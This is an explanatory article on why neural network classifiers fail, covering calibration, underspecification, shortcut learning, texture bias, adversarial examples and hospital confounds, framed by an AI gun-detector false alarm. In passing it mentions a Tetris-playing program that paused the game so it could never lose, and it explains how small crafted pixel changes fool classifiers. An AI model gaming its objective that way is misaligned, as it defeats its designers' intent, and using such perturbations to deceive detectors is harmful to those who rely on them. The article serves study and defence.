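The absence of an alarm can also be misleading. Omnilert's system was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a student shot and killed a classmate. It raised no alarm because the gun was never in view of a camera running the software. A figure like the 95% in the invented example covers only guns that the cameras can see.

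### What a confidence of 90% means

The confidence a system attaches to a single alarm might be a better guide to whether that alarm is right than the system's average accuracy. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

A typical image classifier calculates its confidence from the raw scores that its output units give to the possible labels. If label $k$ has the score $z_k$, its confidence is

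$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This formula, called softmax, makes all the confidences positive and makes them add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three labels give the first label a confidence of about 67%. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give it 99.3%.

The confidence depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −90, −95 and −100 also give 99.3%, even though all three labels might seem to fit terribly. The formula divides 100% among the labels on the list even when the picture shows none of them. High confidence may therefore just mean that one label fits less badly than the others.

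Training tends to push the confidence up further. The usual penalty on a training example is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the confidence in the correct label. If the first label is correct, multiplying the scores by five, from (2, 1, 0) to (10, 5, 0), cuts the penalty from 0.41 to 0.007 without changing the answer. A network large enough to get nearly all its training examples right can keep lowering the penalty this way. It is wrong more often on new pictures, but its scores there are just as far apart.

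Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the effect. They sorted a network's answers into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With $n_b$ of the $n$ answers in bin $b$, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

For a network with 110 layers, tested on small photographs in 100 categories, the calibration error was about 16.5 percentage points, mostly from overconfidence. A small network with a 1990s design was less accurate but much better calibrated. Dividing all the scores by one number, chosen on a separate set of labelled pictures, cut the large network's calibration error to a little over one point. In the example above, dividing (10, 5, 0) by 5 restores the 67%. The division doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so the network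 makes the same mistakes with less confidence.

How well the correction works depends on the pictures used to choose that number. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) gave increasingly distorted data to systems that were well calibrated on ordinary test data. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased, even with the simple correction. Combinations of several separately trained networks stayed better calibrated. The confidence score was thus least reliable under distribution shift, when a supervisor would most want to rely on it.

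In an earlier demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used a kind of artificial evolution to generate images. A computer made random changes to a set of images, kept those that raised a network's confidence in some label, and repeated this for thousands of generations. Some results looked like static and others like abstract patterns. For the patterns, the median confidence across the thousand ImageNet categories was about 88%, and some images scored above 99%. The patterns that Zhou and Firestone later asked people to decipher came from this line of work.

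When the researchers added a category for such images and retrained the ImageNet network, its median confidence in newly bred images fell to about 12%. The same treatment did not protect a network that read handwritten digits. Because a long search produced these images, they prove that high confidence in nonsense is possible, but not that camera images will often cause it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) later showed mathematically that in a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves further from the training data in almost any direction. Real photographs can't move arbitrarily far from that data, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Still, the proof shows that such a network doesn't necessarily become less confident as its input becomes less familiar.

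Newer neural networks do not always become more overconfident as they get larger or more accurate. Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that several newer image models, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older convolutional ones. Their calibration also worsened less under distribution shift.

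More recent work deals mainly with general-purpose language models. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, models had to state their confidence with each answer. The leading models of the time were usually wrong and usually confident, with calibration errors above 70 points. But the organisers had kept only questions that leading models failed, so the gap looks larger than it would on questions chosen without regard to the models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models which write out a long chain of reasoning first were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons with similar models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the remaining overconfidence to the way developers score models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores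 higher than one that admits doubt.

None of this settles what the 90% at Kenwood meant, but a base-rate calculation shows how far such a figure can mislead even when the calibration was once perfect. If a detector is calibrated on a test set in which half the pictures show guns, a confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds were even before the detector processed the picture, so the evidence in the picture multiplied them by 9. If the detector is then used where one object in a million is a gun, the same evidence gives odds of only about 1 to 110,000, although the screen still shows 90%.

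Omnilert may calculate its rating differently, and one alert can't show whether a system is calibrated. But if every alert in Baltimore County had carried a calibrated rating of 90%, about nine in ten would have shown a gun. Fewer than one in a hundred actually needed the police.

### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

Calibration concerns one network's answers, but another problem arises earlier, when training settles on that network rather than a different one. A task is underspecified when many different learned rules fit the training and test data equally well. For example, even numbers all end in 0 in binary, so Marcus's 1997 networks could not learn from them whether to copy the last digit or always put 0 there.

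D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, introduce the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and recover at a rate $\gamma$. Early on, cases grow roughly as $e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$, so the early data reveal the difference between the rates but not the rates themselves. Suppose that cases grow at 0.2 per day. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 fit, and so do 0.6 and 0.4. But the height of the peak depends on the ratio $R=\beta/\gamma$. If nobody is immune at the start, the largest share of people infected at one time is

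$$1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R}$$

This is about 30% for the first pair of rates and 6% for the second. A forecaster who tested both models on the early weeks would find no reason to prefer either.

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, which allows far more such ties. To see whether this matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet photographs with the same program. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training pictures.

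On the standard test, the copies scored almost the same, averaging about 76% correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which are out-of-distribution tests aimed at particular changes in conditions. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would be about 11 points apart on these pictures, compared with half a point on the standard test. A copy that did well on one kind of image damage did not reliably do well on another.

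The team found the same pattern in a medical system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Models that tied on the standard test differed noticeably on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A hospital that bought one of them would in effect have chosen at random, because neither the hospital nor the vendor could have told from the standard score which models would do better with that camera.

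Pixelation lowered the accuracy of all 50 copies by more than 50 points, while the seed changed it by only a few points either way, so most of the failure was common to all of them. Geirhos and colleagues similarly found that networks of quite different designs tend to get the same pictures wrong. But two copies that share most of their errors can still differ by several points in accuracy, and no amount of experience with one copy would predict the errors behind that difference in the other.

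Underspecification explains why engineers can't identify the better model from test scores, but not why training so often produces rules that fail outside the test. That depends on which rules a network learns most easily, and these include shortcuts that work only while conditions stay the same. Underspecification also means that retraining a system with the same data and program produces a new system with its own weak points, so a stress test that last year's version passed is weak evidence about this year's version.

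### Why nobody can point to the faulty line

A programmer who stepped through a neural network's calculations to find the cause of a wrong answer would find no faulty step, because every multiplication and addition is correct. A network labels a clarinet a gun because millions of small products add up to a higher score for "gun" than for anything else, and no single product is the mistake. An engineer can retrain the network until it labels the clarinet correctly. But the same weights help produce every other answer, so retraining may create new errors that only more testing will reveal.

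Explanations of the Kenwood error conflict. The inspector general's report says that the software did not detect the bag as a threat. It attributes the error to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, The Baltimore Banner reports. Allen's description, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student*, fits either account. He said he was holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out".

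An engineer with access to the software could test these explanations without understanding the network. The engineer could edit the bag out of the picture, leave the hand, and see whether the score for "gun" drops, then do the reverse. This would show what mattered in that picture, but not what the software would do with the next one. A test on one picture can't settle the question of racial bias either. The inspector general found none, and the Banner's account says that the software considers only a moving object and not a person's race. But a network can produce more false alarms for one group even if race isn't an input, so checking for bias requires counting false alarms by group.

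Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network reaches its answers. Their most familiar tool is the heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affect the score. Heat maps can reveal that a network relies on the wrong part of a picture, but some are less informative than they look. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, yet the heat maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Those methods were mostly tracing edges, which an engineer could easily have mistaken for an explanation.

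A more ambitious approach looks for the intermediate steps of the calculation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that responds to cars in an image network. It combines units that respond to windows in the upper part of the picture with others that respond to wheels in the lower part. A person can read and check this part of the network, and it looks sensible.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces an error inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named the 2012 paper on the ImageNet network, which he did not write. The researchers found a group of internal features that by default lead the model to say it doesn't know, and another group that switches these off when a name is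 familiar. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch them off, although the model could not recall one of his papers. When the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened such features, the model's answers changed accordingly, which is better evidence for the explanation than its plausibility alone.

This comes close to finding a fault in the ordinary sense. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it works on a simplified copy of the model that leaves part of the calculation unexplained. They also started from an error they already knew about. In the same year, a team at Google DeepMind reported a more discouraging result from using sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding readable features, to detect harmful requests to a language model. On kinds of requests missing from the training data, detectors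 built on these features did worse than a much simpler method applied directly to the network's internal values.

Interpretability can therefore help an engineer explain a known error, and sometimes suggest other inputs to try, but it can't yet list the inputs on which a network will fail. The readable parts of a gun detector might all look as sensible as the windows and wheels of the car unit, and the next false alarm could still come from the part of the calculation that nobody can yet read.

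## What do these systems learn instead of the intended rule?

An engineer who can't read a network's rule can still learn a good deal about it by testing the network on pictures for which different rules give different answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example, in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. But it did no better than guessing once the researchers removed the link between object and position, because it had learned where stars and moons usually appear and nothing useful about what they look like.

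As with Marcus's even numbers, the training data fit both rules equally well, though a person would go by shape without thinking about it.

### Four nested sets of rules

A rule, in this sense, is anything that assigns a label to every possible picture. Geirhos and colleagues sort rules into four sets, each lying inside the next:

$$R_{\text{intended}}\subset R_{\text{test}}\subset R_{\text{train}}\subset R_{\text{all}}$$

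The largest set, $R_{\text{all}}$, includes useless rules such as "call it a star if there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. $R_{\text{train}}$ contains the rules that label the training pictures correctly. One of these is a memorised list of the training pictures and their labels, which doesn't include labels for new pictures. $R_{\text{test}}$ contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test. At least three rules do this for stars and moons, using either shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. $R_{\text{intended}}$ contains the rules that keep working when conditions change in ways people consider irrelevant, which here means going by shape.

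A shortcut is a rule that belongs to $R_{\text{test}}$ but not to $R_{\text{intended}}$, so by definition no in-distribution test can reveal one. An out-of-distribution test can, but only if the shortcut the network has learned fails on it. Varying the size of the stars and moons would expose a network that counts white pixels, but not one that relies on position.

The definition depends on people, because the data alone don't determine which rule is intended. Everyone agrees on the intended rule for stars and moons, but nobody can write down the rule for a task like recognising cows, which is why engineers use machine learning for it. They can only say, case by case, whether an answer is what they had in mind.

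Networks also learn shortcuts from real photographs. Most photographed cows stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails to recognise a cow on a beach. One network labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. People use context too, and recognise objects faster in their usual settings, but they manage much better than networks when the context is missing. Similar shortcuts appear outside animal photographs. One network that seemed to detect pneumonia was partly recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray, and a language model scored above chance on a reasoning test by looking for the word "not". A program trained to play Tetris learned to pause the game so it could never lose.

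### Why training favours the easy feature

Part of the explanation lies in the usual training penalty, $-\ln p_y$, which shrinks as the network's confidence $p_y$ in the correct label grows. How hard training pushes on that label's score, $z_y$, depends on the rate at which the penalty changes with it:

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_y)}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1$$

Before the network has learned to tell two labels apart, $p_y$ is 0.5 and the push on the score is also 0.5. If position is easier to extract than shape and soon raises $p_y$ to 0.99, the push falls to 0.01, so the weights that might have come to detect shape hardly change. Geirhos and colleagues likewise say that the standard penalty encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They cite experiments in which a network relied entirely on a single telltale pixel.

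Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple rules ahead of complex ones. Many researchers had considered it a virtue, since it might explain why huge networks don't just memorise their training examples. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined the harm it can do. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two labels using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all examples of one label lie to the left of a point and all those of the other to the right, while labels that alternate in five bands need four pieces.

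In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half and a small photograph in the bottom half. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck. Four image networks, including ResNet-50, learned to distinguish the two kinds of picture perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, the networks' output scores became unrelated to the correct labels. When they shuffled the vehicles instead, the scores stayed practically the same. The vehicles were also learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% when it had only the vehicles to go on.

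The vehicles didn't affect the scores, so they didn't affect the confidence either. A network that has learned only one feature stays just as confident when everything else in the picture contradicts that feature, which may be one reason confidence is a poor indicator of error.

In another of their experiments, which used artificial data, the simplest feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of several complex features predicted it every time. Small networks trained on the complex features alone got everything right. But when the simple feature was also present, they relied on it exclusively and scored about 95% on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. So simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even when conditions stay the same. Training several networks and combining their answers did not help much, because they all relied on the same feature.

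These results come from data that the researchers constructed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers build data with obvious features. In real photographs, a simple feature seldom predicts the label perfectly. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that when simple features work only for some groups of examples, networks do not ignore the complex ones entirely. The extreme version of the bias is therefore probably rarer in real data.

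Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when the simple feature loses. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels of $N$ training examples in as few bits as possible. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to write down. It also costs extra bits for every label it predicts badly, on average $D(p)$ per example. The total to be made small is

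$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

A system that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds could judge by the background or by the bird's body. In this example, with invented numbers, the background rule takes 100 bits to write down and uses an extra 0.5 bits per photograph, while the body rule takes 1,100 bits and uses an extra 0.1 bits per photograph. The background rule has the lower total below 2,500 photographs and the body rule has the lower total above that, so with enough data the shortcut of judging by the background loses its advantage.

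But suppose a very elaborate rule takes 11,100 bits and wastes nothing. It uses the bird's body and works out from tiny details where each photograph was taken, since some places have more water birds than others. Above 100,000 photographs it beats the body rule, but it may fail on photographs from a place missing from the training data. In this theory, more data can first remove a shortcut and later introduce a subtler one.

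Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits to which they had added misleading colours and watermarks, and they report that networks switched between features much as it predicts. Coloured digits are very different from security camera footage, and the theory treats a network as an ideal compressor, which no real network is. Still, the theory explains why more data can be enough in some cases and no help in others.

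### The cat with elephant skin

The best-known claim about what image networks learn is that they favour texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program to repaint pictures of objects with the surface of something else. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph a tabby cat with 71% confidence and the repainted one an Indian elephant with 64%.

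The researchers showed 1,280 such pictures to people and four networks, and counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet, the 2012 network, chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1%, and VGG-16 17.2%.

Other researchers had already found a hint as to why. They had built a network that could examine only 9-pixel-wide squares of a picture and couldn't take into account how the squares fit together. On ImageNet, the correct label was among its five best guesses 70% of the time, against 92.9% for ResNet-50. Small patches evidently contain enough information to do fairly well, so a network has little need to learn the outline of a cat.

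If networks rely on texture because of their training pictures, different pictures should produce a different rule. The team repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made surface texture useless for telling objects apart. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It also coped better with every kind of distortion the team tested except blurring. The same design can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on its training pictures.

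Later work has cast doubt on the original measurement. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, so the picture contained far more elephant skin than cat. The human participants had also answered by clicking on small icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did, which supports the criticism about backgrounds.

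Burgert and colleagues instead measured how accuracy changed when they removed one kind of information from a picture. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and weakened texture by smoothing out fine detail while keeping the edges. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of normal accuracy that the people and networks kept.

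| Viewer | 9 pieces, shuffled | 36 pieces, shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into 36 pieces and shuffled, but only a fifth when their texture was smoothed. Shuffling keeps the texture, so it should hardly affect a network that mostly recognised patches of texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. But part of the drop may be a reaction to the hard edges that shuffling creates between the pieces, which no training photograph contains.

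The features a network relies on also vary with its task. When the same team trained ResNet-50 on medical images, removing colour usually reduced its performance sharply, while on aerial and satellite images it depended more on texture. Texture is a sensible cue there, because a field of wheat, for example, has no characteristic outline. Relying on texture is a shortcut only when people want the system to use something else.

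Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also criticise how the shape score is calculated. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%, though the first can barely recognise anything. They built a new set of pictures in which both people and networks can easily identify the shapes and textures. On these, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, practically even, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 pictures. However, the new pictures present each cue in a pure form, so the new score measures how well a network can use each cue, which is slightly different from which cue it follows when the two conflict.

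Image models in use in 2025 and 2026 differ in whether they favour texture or shape. Kim and colleagues found that two families of large image models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, favour shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still rely mainly on texture, but that adding language to their training moves them markedly towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes models that also learn to generate pictures as leaning more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do. Training thus seems to matter at least as much as whether a model is convolutional.

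A model can have a high shape score without perceiving shapes as people do. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape that people spot easily. GPT-4o found 15% of the shapes and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%, even when told to look for them. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, which does well on the elephant-skin test, found only 14%.

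Lu and colleagues had more success by imitating how infants' vision develops. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that started out blurred, pale and low in contrast, as a newborn would see them, and gradually changed to match adult vision. One version chose shape over texture 90% of the time, compared with 34% for the same network with normal training. Another version, trained on ImageNet, found 36% of the hidden shapes, well ahead of the general-purpose models. Those models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

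Some recent models make a mistake similar to the elephant-skin one. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" across it. When asked to name the animal they saw, six of seven models answered "dog" in all 50 trials, in English and in Chinese. Most people would presumably answer "cat", but "dog" is not clearly wrong, because the drawing was simple and people often rely on a caption to know what a bad drawing is meant to be.

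### Changes too small to see

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google found that networks could mislabel pictures that look normal to people. By slightly altering a photograph that a network had labelled correctly, such as one of a lion, they could make the network give it an unrelated label, such as "library". Portside's *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, a reprint of a 2019 Nature feature, quotes Yoshua Bengio on the discovery: "It's a type of mistake we would not have imagined would happen."

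These altered pictures are adversarial examples. The simplest explanation for them comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and needs only addition. Suppose a system decides between two labels by multiplying each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. An attacker changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then moves the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

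$$\Delta s=\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

A common picture size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. If these numbers run from 0 to 1 and the attacker changes each by 0.01, nobody will notice. But if the weights average 0.01 in size, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. When the score is the gap between two labels, a shift of 15 multiplies the odds of one against the other by more than three million.

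Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its changes go in random directions and mostly cancel, typically leaving a shift of about 0.04. This explains why a network can tolerate a grainy photograph and still fail on one that looks flawless.

Real networks have many layers and do more than add up weighted pixels, but they respond to small changes almost as if that were all they did. Back-propagation, the procedure used in training, can calculate which way to change each pixel to make an error more likely. In an example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a network labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value was changed by at most 0.007, it labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

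Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected in 2016 that the number of pixels can't be the full explanation. In a larger picture, the attacker has more pixels to change, but the network also has more evidence for the right answer. They described simple linear systems that small changes do not fool. Tiny changes can add up across many pixels, but that doesn't explain why training produces weights that make this so easy.

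Simplicity bias may help explain why small changes can fool a network. If a decision depends on one feature, an attacker can reverse it by altering that feature alone, rather than having to alter many. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, Shah and colleagues calculated a single small change that would fool the network on many pictures, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digit.

### Are the invisible patterns real?

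In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They suggested that photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see or don't use but that really do go with particular labels. A network trained only to be accurate will use any pattern that helps. On this view, an attacker who adds the faint pattern of a cat to a picture of a dog is giving the network real evidence of a cat, though no person would consider it.

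The key experiment used small photographs in ten categories. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network would give it a different label, chosen at random, and then recorded that wrong label as correct. For example, they labeled a picture of a dog "cat" if the network now classified it as a cat. To a person, the altered pictures would look like normal photographs with the wrong labels.

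They then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the alterations were meaningless, it should have done no better than the 10% expected from guessing. It got about 63% right, compared with about 95% for a network trained normally. In a harder version, they gave every picture of one category the label of the next category on the list, so that what people could see in the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got about 44% of ordinary photographs right. It could only have learned to recognize cats, for example, from alterations that people can't see.

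The result also explains why an example made to fool one network often fools others. If the patterns are in the photographs, different networks will learn many of the same ones.

The online journal Distill published a set of replies in the same year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled the network they targeted but rarely fooled another, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. He concluded that some adversarial examples are just bugs. Eric Wallace pointed out that the wrong labels were the first network's own answers, so a new network could imitate the first and pick up some of what it had learned. He showed that networks can learn even from unaltered pictures with wrong labels. Gabriel Goh found that in the version with random labels, some ordinary, robust features were mixed in with the faint ones, though this was much less of a problem in the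 harder version.

None of these replies refutes the main finding. Ilyas and colleagues claimed that useful invisible patterns exist and that attacks exploit them, which can be true even if some attacks exploit plain faults. But their result makes the term "error" less straightforward. These patterns help on ordinary photographs, so a network that uses them is doing what its training rewarded. Its answer on an altered image is wrong because people decide what counts as a cat, based on what they can see.

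Such changes can slightly influence people too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even with unlimited time. The effect was small and appeared only when people had to choose. This suggests that human vision is weakly sensitive to some of the same patterns that can completely change a network's answer.

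### Training against attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, which makes attacks part of the lesson. For each training picture, the computer first searches for the small change that most increases the penalty, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty on the altered picture. In the notation used for ordinary training, with $\delta$ for the change and $\epsilon$ for the largest change allowed to any pixel value, the aim is to find weights that make this small:

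$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The search adds several calculations per picture, which makes training much slower. It also tends to lower accuracy on normal pictures, as you would expect if the network has to give up patterns that are useful but easy to tamper with.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image networks by how many pictures they get right under a fixed set of strong attacks. For small photographs in ten categories, with changes of up to about 3% of the brightness range, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% in 2024, a record at the time. The same network got about 94% right without attacks. On ImageNet, with changes half as large, Liu and colleagues reported about 60% in 2023, compared with 79% without attacks. A network not trained to resist attacks typically gets close to zero. Bartoldson and colleagues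 found that people also get only about 90% of the attacked small photographs right, and the attack has spoiled some of these pictures, so the highest achievable score is below 100%.

Those percentages apply only to the kind of change the leaderboard allows. The Nature feature reports a warning from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that training a network to withstand one kind of attack can weaken it against others. Lu and colleagues similarly found that networks with adversarial training did well against attacks closely related to those they had trained on. But when random pixels turned black or white, those networks were only about half as accurate as the network trained with simulated infant vision, which had never trained on attacks. Against one standard attack, the infant-vision network got 39% right, while the same design with normal training got 11%.

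Most errors in everyday use involve no attacker. Nobody had altered the image of Taki Allen's bag of Doritos to deceive a gun detector. Adversarial examples are therefore little guide to how often a system will fail by accident, but they do prove that inputs a system gets wrong can be extremely close to ones it gets right. Accidental errors can be just as strange. Hendrycks and his team collected unaltered photographs that leading networks got wrong, including a mushroom labelled a pretzel and a dragonfly labelled a manhole cover.

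### Rats and students do it too

Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by seeing slight differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats turned out to be smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a researcher's recollection, not a published experiment, but psychologists have documented the general problem well. They use the term "blocking" for cases where an animal that has learned that a flash of light means food may fail to learn that a second signal means the same, even when the second signal is just as reliable. The networks that learned the digit and ignored the vehicle failed in a very similar way.

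Students also take shortcuts. One who memorizes a history book may outscore a classmate who understands the subject if the exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had. Such an exam is like an in-distribution test because it can't distinguish memory from understanding, which an essay question would be more likely to do.

Rats, students and networks all learn whatever happens to go with the right answer when a test can be passed that way. These cases weaken the claim that deep learning is defective because it does this. In each case, the fault lies partly with the test's designer, who assumed that a good score could be achieved in only one way.

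But people and networks still take different shortcuts. Nobody who already knows what a star is would sort stars by their position. Bengio's explanation is that "we know from prior experience which features are the salient ones." A network that starts from random weights has no such experience, which gives some support to Marcus and Davis's view that narrow systems lack background knowledge. But the results of training with captions, or with simulated infant vision, suggest that suitable training can supply some of that knowledge, at least for shape, without anyone building it in.

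People can usually guess a student's shortcuts because they have taken the same ones. The rats' shortcut was harder to guess because the experimenters were thinking about eyesight, and rats rely heavily on smell. Engineers testing an image network know even less about what it can detect than the experimenters knew about rats. They can rule out the shortcuts they think of, such as grass behind cows, but some of the ones they miss will be patterns people can't see.

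## How do the training data lead to errors?

The shortcuts a network can learn depend on its training data, and those data can be faulty in four ways. A feature may correlate with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Some kinds of case may be missing. Some labels may be wrong. The world may change after training, so the data no longer match it. Much of the best evidence comes from medical imaging, because researchers can compare hospitals that do the same job with different machines and patients.

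### Guessing the disease from the hospital

Researchers often judge a diagnostic system by its AUC. This is the probability that the system scores a random scan from a patient with the disease higher than a random scan from a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

In an invented example, hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays. Pneumonia is present in 30% of those from A and 1% of those from B. A rule ignores the lungs and simply scores every scan from A above every scan from B. There are 310 scans with pneumonia and 1,690 without, which makes 523,900 pairs. In 297,000 pairs (300 × 990), the scan with pneumonia comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 7,000 pairs (10 × 700), it is the other way round and the rule is wrong. In the remaining 219,900 pairs, both scans come from the same hospital and tie, which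 counts as half right:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{297{,}000+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 219{,}900}{523{,}900}\approx 0.78$$

Within either hospital, every pair of scans is tied, so the AUC is 0.5. The rule is useless to a doctor at A or B, but its AUC will again be 0.78 in an in-distribution test on new scans from both hospitals.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports something very similar in real neural networks. The researchers gathered 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH scans, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans. The researchers trained one neural network on NIH scans, one on Mount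 Sinai scans and one on both, then tested each on scans from patients who were not in its training data. The table gives the AUC on each set of test scans.

| Training scans | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did significantly worse on scans from the other hospital than on scans from their own. The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the pooled scans, far above its score at either hospital alone. As in the invented example, a network can raise its score on a test that mixes the two hospitals by telling them apart. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule using only the hospital a scan came from would score 0.861 on the pooled scans.

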